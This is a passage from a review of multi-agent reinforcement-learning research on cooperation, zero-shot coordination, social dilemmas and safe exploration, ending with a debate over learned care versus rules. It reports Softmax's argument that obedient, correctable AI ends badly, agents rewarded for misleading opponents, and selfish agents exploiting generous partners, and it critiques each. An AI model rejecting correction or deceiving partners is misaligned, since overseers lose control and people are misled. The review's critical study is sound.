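Rewarding predictability worked better than rewarding curiosity in the two small teams. The best versions of the two approaches tied with five identical agents, and rewarding curiosity worked clearly better with six agents of different sizes and speeds. Ma and colleagues suspect that the alignment reward becomes misleading because agents find it harder to predict many different neighbours. Each figure is an average of five training runs, and some of the smaller gaps are within the usual variation between runs.

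They also suggest that curiosity did poorly elsewhere because those tasks need little exploration. They argue that in a search and rescue, curiosity would help with the search and predictability with the rescue. This reading of the table seems right to me, but they didn't test a task that needed both.

An agent can be predictable without being kind. One that always pushes its neighbour aside at the same door is perfectly predictable, and one that stands still is easier to predict than one that helps. Only the task reward discourages these behaviours. For competitive games, Ma and colleagues reversed the sign of the predictability reward for opponents, so that agents received more reward for surprising them. This version did best in three of four competitive games with small teams. By design, it rewards agents for misleading others, which is fine in football but would be a problem if an agent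 misclassified a person as an opponent.

### Fairness and other agents' options

Edward Hughes and colleagues took a reward from behavioural economics in 2018. It makes an agent dislike inequality, and for two agents it is:

u_i = r_i − α · max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β · max(r_i − r_j, 0)

The first penalty is often called envy, because it applies when the other agent has more, and the second is called guilt. Here *r* is a running total of task rewards in which older ones count for less. The reward is therefore not purely intrinsic, since it depends on every agent's task rewards.

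Guilt can make sharing worthwhile. If an agent has 6 and its partner has 2, giving away 1 leaves the agent with 1 less but narrows the gap by 2, so the gift raises its utility whenever β is above 0.5. Envy can help when it leads agents to restrain others who take too much from a common supply. But it can also reward destruction. Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent has 2 while its partner has 6, so that its utility is 2 − 2 = 0. If it gives up 1 to destroy 4 of its partner's, it has 1 and the partner has 2, and its utility rises to 0.5 even though both are poorer.

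In 2021 Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues proposed an altruistic reward that doesn't require knowing what the other agent wants. The helper tries to increase the variety of states that the other agent could be in *n* steps later:

r_i = H( S_j at time t + n | s_t )

If the other agent is shut in a space with two equally likely squares, the entropy H is 1 bit. If the helper opens a door and eight squares become equally likely, H rises to 3 bits. The reward is closely related to empowerment, but the helper maximises the other agent's options instead of its own. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* likewise produces egoistic or altruistic behaviour from one measure by changing whose empowerment the agent maximises.

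This reward comes closest to concern for a partner, since it gives the helper a reason not to trap or disable anyone it is helping, but it can still encourage harmful behaviour. Entropy, unlike empowerment, counts variety that comes from chance, so the helper could earn more by pushing its partner onto ice, where it might slide in any direction. If the helper forecasts from the partner's usual behaviour, a partner that has sat down to rest has only one likely future, and the helper could increase its reward by taking away the chair. The reward also ignores the partner's intentions, so the helper would open doors for a burglar.

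### A gift that nobody sees

All of these rewards require the agent to observe or estimate something about others, but the effect of a helpful act is often hidden. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards) gives the example of a neighbour who leaves a parking space free for you. You benefit, but may never know that anyone chose to leave it.

Their 2026 study in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* turns this into a small game called the Manitokan task, named after a practice among Indigenous peoples of the North American plains of leaving goods for others to find. Two agents in a grid each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 if both doors are open within 150 steps. The first agent should use the key and then drop it, since keeping it earns nothing.

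Each agent sees only the nine squares around it. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there or nobody has touched it yet. An agent that drops the key usually doesn't see what happens next, and any reward comes later. Early in training the reward rarely comes, because the partner hasn't yet learned to use a key. An agent that drops the key before opening its own door also loses the reward for that door.

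Malenfant and Richards tried nine learning algorithms, most of them designed for teams. Agents trained with any of the nine opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. The random agents sometimes dropped the key by accident, while the trained agents hardly ever dropped it at the right time. With three of the algorithms, agents still learned the selfish half of the task, opening their own door, fairly well. MAVEN, designed to make teams explore more thoroughly, failed too.

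The researchers then tried to make the task easier for some of the algorithms. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help. Telling them which action they had just taken helped only the simplest method, plain policy gradient, which makes actions more likely when they come before a high return. All the agents had a memory, so an agent that knew its last action could remember dropping the key and connect that to the shared reward when it arrived.

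The three more elaborate algorithms still failed when given the same information. Malenfant and Richards suspect that one cause is the limit some algorithms, including PPO, place on how much the policy can change in one update, but they say they haven't fully resolved the question.

Even the plain agents' success rates varied widely over time and between runs. Each agent's shared reward depends on a partner that is also changing, so the value of dropping the key keeps changing too. Malenfant and Richards added a correction for this to the learning rule. It worked best when each agent used its own policy as a stand-in for its partner's, which is reasonable here because both face the same task. Learning was then steadier than with LOLA, an older method that uses the partner's actual policy, but the designer has to split the reward into individual and shared parts. The experiments support the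 correction better than the mathematics does, because the derivation treats the two agents' contributions as statistically independent, which is hard to reconcile with a reward that requires both.

The successful agents had learned that dropping the key leads to a reward. They had no world model in which a partner picks it up and opens a door, so they would presumably keep dropping it for a while after the partner had left. A curiosity bonus wouldn't necessarily teach them more, because it depends on what an agent observes, and one that drops the key and walks away sees nothing unusual. But agents can see each other at close range, so one that stayed near the key out of curiosity might see its partner take it. Malenfant and Richards didn't test an agent with both a world model and a reason to stay and look.

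## Whether learned cooperation carries over to new partners and new settings

The few agents that learned to leave the key for their partner in the Manitokan task had practised with that partner in that grid. Under the fourth claim, an agent that understands consequences should also be able to cooperate with a stranger, or in a place it has never seen.

How hard it is to carry cooperation over to new partners and settings depends on the rewards. Two agents that share a reward cannot gain at each other's expense, so they only have to coordinate, like two people carrying a sofa who must agree which way to turn it. In a social dilemma, each agent can gain at the other's expense, so an agent that knows how to cooperate may still earn more by refusing. Most of the experiments use shared rewards.

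New partners and new settings cause different problems. Two agents that share a corridor by habit may collide with a newcomer. If someone moves both of the corridor's doors to the far end, the same two agents may not find a door.

### Nine identical levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, both get a reward. Nine levers give 1 and the tenth gives 0.9.

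Suppose two agents each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the odd one. In self-play, an agent practises with a copy of itself and soon settles on one of the nine, say lever 4, earning 1 every time. Another training run may settle on lever 7. Each choice is a convention, since the nine levers are equally good. Two agents from separate runs choose the same lever one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the odd lever, but agents trained in self-play learn to avoid it because they can earn 1 with a copy of themselves.

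A better world model wouldn't solve this problem, because an agent can know exactly what all ten levers do and still not know which one a stranger will pull.

Researchers measure the problem with cross-play. They run the same training method twice with different random seeds, A and B, and swap the partners. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write the score as:

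XP = average over pairs of runs of [ J(π¹_A, π²_B) + J(π¹_B, π²_A) ] / 2

The cross-play score uses J(π¹_A, π²_B), where J is the expected return, π¹_A is the policy that run A learned for the first player, and π²_B is the policy that run B learned for the second. The self-play score uses J(π¹_A, π²_A), which pairs two policies from the same run. In the lever game, self-play agents score 1 with their own partners and 0.11 in cross-play.

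Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, shuffles the labels during training:

π* = the policy that maximises the average over φ of J( π¹, φ(π²) )

Here φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. When the agent pulls lever 4, its partner's "lever 4" may be any of the nine interchangeable levers, so agreeing on a number no longer works. The odd lever can't be swapped with any other, so the agent learns to choose it.

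Other-play was also tested in Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank, and together can score up to 25 points. One self-play agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play shuffled the colours to discourage such codes.

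| Training | With its own partner | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The problem in the third column can't be seen from the second. In the "card prediction" rows, the agent also learned to predict whether each of its hidden cards was safe to play or discard. This improved play with strangers even more than other-play did. Hu and colleagues suggest that it led agents to act on what they could infer about the cards rather than on private codes.

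Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with the best other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a leading self-play agent, averaging 9.15. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a good cross-play score with such similar partners is weak evidence that an agent will play well with people.

Other-play works only if the designer can list the relabellings. It can also leave ties, as Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021). Suppose an eleventh lever also gave a reward of 0.9 but lit a lamp. No relabelling could swap it with the other 0.9 lever, so separate runs of other-play could again settle on different levers.

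### More partners

Most later work uses *Overcooked*, a game with five standard kitchens in which two cooks carry onions to a pot, plate the soup and deliver it for a shared reward. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), a harder version by Tobias Gessler and colleagues, self-play agents signaled to each other by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With unfamiliar partners, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong recipe. None of the methods tested solved the benchmark.

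An obvious remedy is to practise with many partners. Fictitious Co-Play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, first trains several self-play pairs from different seeds. It saves copies of them from early, middle and late in training, so the collection includes both unskilled and skilled partners. A new agent, the cooperator, then trains with partners drawn from this collection. In the lever game, it would meet partners that choose different levers. In a longer game, it can watch what its partner does and respond.

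Ni and colleagues argue that the cooperator may not learn to respond to its partner at all. In their example, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it to Bob with a letter. Her private code matches each number to a different one of four letters, so there are 24 possible codes. Bob can guess the number, gaining 1 if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or pass for 0. After each of the 16 rounds he learns the true number. If Bob ignores his experience of Alice, a guess loses 0.5 on average, so he should always pass. If he passes only until he has decoded three of the letters, which give away the fourth, he can guess correctly in about 12 of the 16 rounds. The second policy is far better but harder to learn, and they found that a single cooperator became less able to adapt as they added more kinds of Alice.

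They therefore group partners by how well they do in cross-play with one another, train a specialist for each group, and choose among the specialists with a network that infers the partner's intentions. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a similar agent that predicts what each type of partner would do next and shifts its belief towards the types whose predicted actions match what its partner does. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) train a transformer on records of past games so that it can adjust to a new partner over several games without changing its weights. This isn't strictly zero-shot, but most human teams also get a few games to adjust.

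### More kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent through self-play. It practised only with a copy of itself, but in a different layout each time.

The first test used a small grid where two agents must reach two different green squares. Self-play in a fixed grid produces conventions such as "red goes up, blue goes down". If the squares and starting positions keep changing, these conventions stop being useful, and the agents have to look at where the squares and their partner are. Agents trained on varied grids scored 0.931 with new partners in a new grid, where perfect play would score 0.955. Without a memory, they never earned a positive score, presumably because they couldn't use their partner's earlier moves.

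Jha and colleagues wrote a generator for *Overcooked* that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. Agents trained in a single kitchen, including those trained with Fictitious Co-Play, earned no reward in 100 new ones. Jha and colleagues think such agents learn sequences like "move to the third cell from the left and interact" instead of "cook onions and deliver them". Agents trained on varied kitchens could work in the new ones. They also did better with unfamiliar partners in the five standard kitchens, which they had never seen, than agents that had trained there.

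Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The agents trained on varied kitchens scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play did, but lower than E3T. E3T trains in the test kitchen with a partially random partner and learns to predict the partner's actions. People nevertheless rated the agents trained on varied kitchens more adaptable and less frustrating, and collided with them less often. The researchers suggest that getting out of people's way is a general norm, though it can lower the score when the person is playing badly.

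Combining the two remedies failed at first. When Jha and colleagues made the partner act randomly half the time, the agent's score with strangers in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They blame the extra noise and think a larger network and longer training would help.

### Blocking the usual route

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners without changing the kitchen. During training they pick a state *s̃*, such as standing at a certain counter, and penalise the partner for reaching it:

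r̃ = r − α, if the next state is *s̃*

The partner still has to make soup, so it finds another way to make it. In practice, the penalty grows as the partner gets closer to the blocked state. The main agent plays for the ordinary reward, sometimes with a copy of itself and sometimes with a penalised partner, and doesn't know which state is blocked. The penalty is an imposed rule, but its purpose is to make the partners differ from one another.

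Some states are essential, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate. The method estimates how much return blocking each state would lose, ΔV, and chooses states to block with probability proportional to exp(−β · ΔV). During training, β rises from 0 to 1. By the end, if blocking one state would lose 2 more units of return than blocking another, the first is about 0.14 times as likely to be blocked.

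In a game where four agents must reach four different squares, there are 24 ways to divide the squares among them. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own partners and 77 with strangers. The best rival method reached 236 with strangers, and state blocking reached 957. The *Overcooked* scores were less lopsided:

| Training | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
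|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, own partner | 158 | 287 | 253 | 200 |
| Self-play, stranger | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play, stranger | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| Varied kitchens, stranger | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State blocking, stranger | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

State blocking also did best in tests with 40 human players. But Kang and colleagues tuned its settings for each environment and tested it only in the five kitchens where it had trained. The agents trained on varied kitchens normally have not trained in those five, so the comparison probably puts them at a disadvantage.

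The table also conflicts with Jha and colleagues' conclusion that training in varied settings can improve coordination with strangers more than training with varied partners. Here Fictitious Co-Play did clearly better in two kitchens, and the two methods were close in the others. One possible reason is that Kang and colleagues trained Fictitious Co-Play for 30 million steps, compared with 3 billion in the earlier study.

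### Strangers in unfamiliar kitchens

A household robot would meet new people in new kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, train for both at once. Two of the four researchers had also worked on Jha and colleagues' study. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Several partners each train in self-play across generated kitchens. The researchers save early, middle and late versions of six of them.
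2. They freeze these partners. A cooperator then trains with a randomly chosen partner in a randomly generated kitchen.

Because so much varies, the cooperator gets extra help from a prediction task. A recurrent network compresses everything it has observed so far into a summary *z*. One output of the network uses *z* to choose an action, and another uses *z* and that action to predict the next state. The network trains to maximise:

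J = average return − λ · average of [ −log p( s′ | z, a ) ]

The last term is the surprise from the earlier discussion of noisy televisions. Here, training adjusts the network to reduce surprise, and the agent gets no reward for seeking it. The next state depends on both cooks, so *z* has to contain information about the partner as well as the kitchen. For example, if the partner is about to drop an onion into the pot, a correct prediction must include the partner's move and the extra onion.

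Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on a foraging task, a lever game with two levers on a map, in which two agents must meet at one of two goals and stay there. They held back some goal positions and some partners for testing. Every method did well with familiar partners and familiar positions. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals were in new positions. Agents trained in self-play on varied positions handled new positions but did worse with new partners, and they scored about half as much as the combined method when both were new.

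Varied settings don't always prevent conventions. Two agents could agree to meet at the upper goal, while a pair from another run always meets at the left one. Either convention works wherever the goals are.

In *Overcooked*, the combined method had the highest average score with new partners in the five standard kitchens, although it had never trained in them and most of the methods it was compared with had. In 100 generated kitchens, all five methods that trained in a single kitchen failed, and the combined method again scored higher than training in varied kitchens alone.

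Finally, 73 people each played with six agents, in random order, in one of two standard kitchens. The combined method earned the highest scores, and people rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. This is the best evidence so far that learned coordination can carry over to new partners and new settings at once. But the comparison left out state blocking, as well as E3T, which had earned more points with people than Jha and colleagues' agents did.

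The new kitchens also differ little from the standard ones. The generator takes its walls from the five standard kitchens, moves the onions, plates, pots and serving points, and sometimes rotates the result. The recipe, the actions and the reward stay the same. An agent that passes has learned to make onion soup with unfamiliar partners in many arrangements of familiar rooms, but it presumably couldn't do a different task, such as washing dishes.

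### What prediction added

When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, scores with strangers clearly dropped. State blocking also includes a network that predicts the partner's actions, and removing it lowered the score in Counter Circuit from 168 to 142, though scores varied by about 30 between runs. Including the Hanabi result, learning to predict something seems to have helped agents play with strangers in three cases. But the Hanabi agents predicted a hidden fact about their own cards, and only Zhang and colleagues' agent predicted the joint result of its own action and its partner's.

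A simple classifier could use the summary *z* to tell whether the partner came from early, middle or late in training, and its predictions improved as the game went on. When people played, the classifier's estimate of their skill loosely tracked how much *Overcooked* experience they reported.

The agent's behaviour also changed with its partner, which would not happen if it were following a fixed habit. In one situation, the agent holds an onion and can add it to a pot that already contains two or to a nearer pot that contains one. With a skilled partner, it tends to use the nearer pot, and Zhang and colleagues think it expects the partner to add the next onion. With a weak partner, it tends to complete the fuller pot so that at least one soup gets cooked.

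The variety of the partners doesn't by itself explain the method's advantage. The researchers measured variety by applying MAX's formula for disagreement among world models to the partners' behaviour. The method's partners scored 0.30, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play's and 0.43 for those of CoMeDi, a rival method designed to produce varied partners.

This evidence supports the idea that learning consequences helps an agent cooperate, but the agent's predictions only shape the summary from which an ordinary model-free policy chooses actions. The agent doesn't plan with them. The results also don't depend on curiosity, since the only reward was for soup.

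PACE, a 2024 method by Long Ma and colleagues, was the closest to curiosity in the comparison because it rewards an agent for identifying its partner. It did worse than the combined method. Wang and colleagues criticise PACE for matching strangers to partners from training, which can fail when a stranger does something new. But PACE trained in one kitchen at a time, so its result is weak evidence against rewarding an agent for learning about its partner.

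None of these studies trained an agent on a curiosity reward and then tested it with an unfamiliar partner in an unfamiliar setting, which is what the fourth claim is about. An easy way to try this would be to add a curiosity reward to the second stage of Zhang and colleagues' method. The reward might encourage the cooperator to test how its partner responds, but it might also lead the cooperator to prefer erratic partners to competent ones.

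### When the other player can gain by defecting

In all the games so far, an agent that lets its partner down also hurts itself. In a social dilemma, it can gain by doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players might earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and its partner 0. A player then earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. An agent that has learned to always cooperate earns 3 with a copy of itself but 0 with a stranger who defects. To do well with strangers, it has to cooperate with some and protect itself from others.

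DeepMind's Melting Pot is the main test of whether learned cooperation carries over. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 test scenarios, which its designers think require an understanding of trust, forgiveness and deception, among other things. Researchers train a group of agents in a game, then score the group on how well some of its members do alongside "background" players they have never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents already know the game, so the benchmark tests them with new partners but not in new settings.

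A 2023 contest used Melting Pot to compare agents in games with mixed motives, and several entries beat the established baselines. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), researchers trained partners for such games that cared about others' rewards to different degrees, then trained a purely selfish agent with them. This improved the agent's results with unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot in some situations. But a selfish agent that learns to recognise generous partners may also learn to exploit them, so a higher score for the agent doesn't necessarily mean more cooperation.

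Researchers have hardly tested this in agents with world models. *CoDreamer* (2024) trained Dreamer-based agents in four Melting Pot games, where they clearly outperformed a model-free method. However, it left out the scenarios with unfamiliar players and gave every agent the sum of everyone's rewards, which removed the incentive to defect.

### From one dilemma to another

Language models make it easier to change the game, because a new one can be described in a few lines of text. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues trained a small language model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on moral theories. A utilitarian version rewarded an outcome, the sum of both players' payoffs. A deontological version enforced a rule by penalising defection against a partner who had just cooperated. Some of what the model learned carried over to other games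 with two players and two actions.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training was long and the test games resembled the training game, so it is hard to show that the model had generalised. This objection seems fair, because a model that had learned only "choose the first action unless the other player just chose the second" could do well in several of these games without considering anyone's payoffs.

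Lu, Chen and Hansen took a different approach in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples generated from a formula for what an agent values. Their "rational" agent values only its own payoff, while the "moral" one gives half the weight to a second consideration, which in its simplest form is what would happen if everyone acted the same way:

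u = (1 − κ) · own payoff + κ · own payoff if both players act this way

Fine-tuning on a fairly small set of examples produced two agents that behaved clearly differently in three kinds of game. Both sometimes chose actions that didn't fit their stated beliefs about the other player.

Earlier work summarised in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that teaching a model to cooperate can also make it easier to exploit. The 2025 paper itself put language models into dilemmas with a moral side and varied the opponent's behaviour and the risk to the model's own survival in the game. No model behaved morally throughout, but the paper tested models from 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

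Transfer between similar games also can't show how an agent behaves when it has more to gain by defecting. With κ = 0.5 and the payoffs above, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3, while defecting is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, so the agent cooperates. If the lone defector's payoff rises from 4 to 5.5, defecting is worth 3.25 and the agent defects, even though its values haven't changed and it still understands the game perfectly. The switch comes at a payoff of 5, so an agent tested only below that would look reliably cooperative. Nobody seems to have taken agents that learned to cooperate and increased the gain from defecting step by step to find where they stop cooperating.

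## Whether knowing consequences can replace rules

Most designers would want to restrict an agent that cooperates only until defecting pays better. Some advocates of learning from consequences hope to make the restriction unnecessary. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every list of rules is incomplete, because the people who write it can't foresee every situation.
2. An agent that predicts the effects of its actions can handle the situations the rules missed.
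3. An agent that learns among others comes to value effects that are good for them.
4. Such an agent therefore needs fewer rules.

Suppose a household robot has the rule "never open the front door to a stranger", and a paramedic knocks after its owner collapses. A robot that only follows the rule leaves the door shut, while one that predicts what will happen to the owner may open it. The first step of the argument is hard to dispute, and this example shows why the second is appealing. But a robot could accurately predict the owner's death and still not open the door, so the argument depends mostly on the third step.

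### Organic alignment

*Align to flourish* makes the fullest case for that step. It is the mission statement of Softmax, a company co-founded by Emmett Shear, who also co-founded Twitch. Softmax defines alignment between individuals as sharing fundamental goals. In organic alignment, individuals that depend on one another come to share the goal of helping the whole group flourish. Liver and muscle cells, for example, do different work but both serve the body. Softmax wants to reproduce this with reinforcement learners in simple game-like worlds. Small groups would learn to align and then act as larger agents, which would learn to align in turn, until they could align with people.

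Softmax contrasts this with "hierarchical" alignment, in which an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. That works until the person or the rules are wrong, which Softmax argues becomes more likely as the system gets smarter. Control would then work best on weak systems, which need it least. This argument has some merit. A robot that can't open doors needs no rule about them, while a very capable one will meet situations that nobody considered when writing the rules. But a capable agent with slightly wrong values is also more dangerous than a weak one. Softmax expects smarter agents to be better at aligning themselves, but that ability helps only if their values lead them to try.

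The comparison with cells is weaker than it looks, because the cells of a body carry nearly the same genes and most can pass them on only by helping the body to reproduce. AI systems and people have no such tie. Even with it, some cells turn cancerous, and Shear accepts the parallel. He has said that failures of organic alignment look like cancer, while failures of hierarchical alignment look like coups. He adds that a body needs an immune system as well as cells that try to stay aligned. An immune system is a form of control, since it kills misbehaving cells whatever their goals, and Softmax's approach seems to need an equivalent.

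Readers on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, raised other objections in the comments on *Alignment first, intelligence later*, a post about Softmax's approach. One wanted AI that accepts correction and precisely follows a specification, and couldn't see how training in simulated worlds would produce it. Someone replying for Softmax, probably Shear, agreed that the approach "cannot possibly create an AI that matches a fixed specification". They argued that any specification is only a model of what is good, and that every model fails in situations far enough from those it was made for. They also argued that making the AI obedient ends badly, because people sometimes want bad things or ask for them by mistake. In their view, only an AI that sees itself as part of human civilisation and wants it to flourish can be safe.

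The reader answered that an AI could endorse its values on reflection and still follow a specification, since people often endorse quite narrow drives of their own. The reply's own premise also weakens it. If every model of goodness fails in situations far from those it was made in, the care that agents learn in small game worlds may fail too. The agents that coordinated with unfamiliar partners in new kitchens all shared a reward for soup, so their success is weak evidence that such care would carry over to other settings.

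Another reader pointed out that people align organically too, and that the process has produced Stalin and Mao. The reader also worried that aligned AIs might come to see people as parasites on the group, and found no answer from Softmax. Shear has elsewhere called an AI that tries to take over everything "cancerous". That is a fair name for the failure, but it leaves open who would stop such an AI.

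Beren Millidge's essay *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) proposes fixing a few fundamental invariants in an AI's values and letting the AI revise the rest. Fixing all of its values risks locking in a mistake, while letting them all evolve freely risks ending with something nobody would recognise as moral. The proposal seems more sensible than either extreme, although the invariants would themselves be a short list of rules that someone would have to get right.

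### Foreseeing harm and minding it

Curiosity could support the third step if it made agents care about the people they were curious about. Steve Byrnes, who introduced his work on brain-like AI in the talk *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, thinks a curiosity drive would instead compete with people's interests. He expects designers to include one because an AI that starts from nothing can't learn about a complex world without it, but he thinks it makes the AI more capable without making it care more about people. In an exchange on LessWrong, he imagined an AI that finds him on fire and feels torn between saving him and finding out how burning people behave.

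A curious agent's reward is usually r_ext + β · r_int, the external reward plus a weighted curiosity bonus, so a large enough bonus can outweigh a penalty for harm. If β is 0.1 and harming someone reduces r_ext by 1, the agent's total reward increases when the harm leads to a discovery with a curiosity bonus above 10. A smaller β raises this threshold, but only setting β to 0, which also removes the curiosity bonus, eliminates the trade-off.

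Another participant defended curiosity, arguing that an AI rescuing someone from a burning house has to consider every option and might never notice the fire hose without it. Byrnes replied that curiosity affects whether the rescue succeeds, but he worries about whether the AI attempts it. He argued that an AI that wanted the person to live would look for a hose anyway, just as people read boring books when they need the information. He therefore thinks designers could switch off the curiosity drive once the AI knows enough to seek information for a purpose.

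Byrnes seems right about this, but there is a better defence, which draws on a third participant's distinction between curiosity in general and uncertainty about what one's own objective means. A robot that wants to help its owner, but isn't sure what the owner wants, has good reason to find out before it acts. This kind of curiosity does serve people, but it can't be the source of the robot's wish to help, because it depends on that wish.

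In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares similarly separates behaviour from motive. An AI needs to investigate surprises to achieve difficult things, but it needn't value investigation for its own sake. One commenter extended the point to kindness, since a mind might act kindly because that is useful. This is a serious problem for the third step, because in a group where cooperation is useful, an agent that values its partners and one that merely uses them can behave identically, and training rewards both.

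Researchers disagree about whether powerful AI will be curious. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents will learn curiosity if it raises their reward and otherwise won't. Robots that pool all their experience, or learn from recordings of people, may need little of it. A commenter on Soares's post objects that a curiosity drive is a very effective way for an AI to become capable, so powerful systems will have one unless designers work to leave it out.

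Even a curious AI might not care about people. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the hope that a superintelligence would share our curiosity and therefore look after us. Soares adds in his post that keeping people around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy curiosity.

### Learning what breaks by breaking it

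An agent that does mind causing harm still has to know which actions cause it. If it finds out by trying them, the cost adds up quickly. Suppose each new action has a 0.1% chance of irreversible damage. The chance of at least one such event in 1,000 trials is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

To keep the total risk below 1%, the agent could try only ten new actions. The agents that explored *Craftax* took five million steps.

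In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (first appeared in 2020), Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved more generally that an asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The proof assumes, roughly, that life never becomes almost perfect for the agent. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually performs about as well as possible in any environment from a very broad class. To guarantee this, it can never stop testing strategies it has neglected, because one of them might turn out to be better, so it will eventually try a fatal strategy if there is one.

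Real agents don't need this guarantee. A designer can let exploration stop and accept that the agent may miss something better. The theorem therefore implies that thorough exploration is dangerous, not that every curious robot will destroy itself.

One reply is to explore in a simulator, where damage does no real harm. Silver's plan for a world built to teach agents has this advantage. But a simulator contains only the dangers that its builders included or created by accident, and the robot will still face others in the real world.

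An agent can also test actions in its world model before taking them. This helps with dangers the model already represents, but a model that has not been trained on rotten floors will predict that a rotten floor holds. A curiosity bonus can then increase the risk. A Plan2Explore agent, for example, would earn a bonus for stepping on a floor that its models disagree about. Subtracting the disagreement from the reward instead would keep the agent on floors it knows but also stop most exploration.

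Supervision is a third option. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a human or machine mentor. It does this more often when it predicts it will learn more, and it eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor. It need never try anything the mentor wouldn't, so it may miss discoveries that the mentor wouldn't make. In 2017 William Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four hours and block disastrous moves, then trained a program to take over the blocking. This prevented every disaster when they were simple to recognise, but not when they were more complex. The researchers calculated that harder environments would need an infeasible amount of human labour.

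### A price on side effects

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed another remedy in 2019, attainable utility preservation. It penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve later:

r = r_ext(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

The agent has *n* auxiliary goals. Each Qᵢ estimates how well the agent could still do at goal *i* after taking action *a*, or after doing nothing, and λ scales the penalty.

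Suppose the household robot can earn 10 by carrying a tray straight across the room and knocking over a vase, or 9 by walking round the vase. One of its three auxiliary goals is to dust the vase, which would be worth 5 if the vase survived. Breaking the vase reduces that value to 0 and doesn't affect the other two, so the average change is about 1.67. With λ = 1, the direct route is worth 8.33, so the robot walks round. With λ = 0.5, the direct route is worth 9.17, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase.

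Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour in small grid worlds. Their method penalises actions that increase or reduce the agent's ability to achieve these goals. Penalising increases discourages the agent from gathering power, which an empowerment reward would encourage.

But the agent has to learn the auxiliary values, and an agent that has never seen a vase break may not know that a broken vase can no longer be dusted. The formula also protects only the agent's own future options, so it may not penalize throwing away letters that matter only to the owner. The method makes exploration less destructive, but it doesn't settle what counts as harm.

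### What a rule is good for

The door rule has a cost when a real paramedic knocks. It also has benefits that a better world model doesn't provide.

People can predict what a robot that follows the rule will do without knowing what it believes. The owner can go to bed knowing the door will stay shut. To predict a robot that weighs consequences, the owner would have to know what it thinks of each visitor and how it values the possible outcomes.

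A rule is also easier to verify. An engineer can tell whether the robot broke it from the record of who came in, and might even prove in advance that the robot can't operate the lock. Checking a decision based on consequences means checking the prediction, and the outcome may not show whether the prediction was reasonable, since a robot could predict badly and let in ten strangers without anything going wrong.

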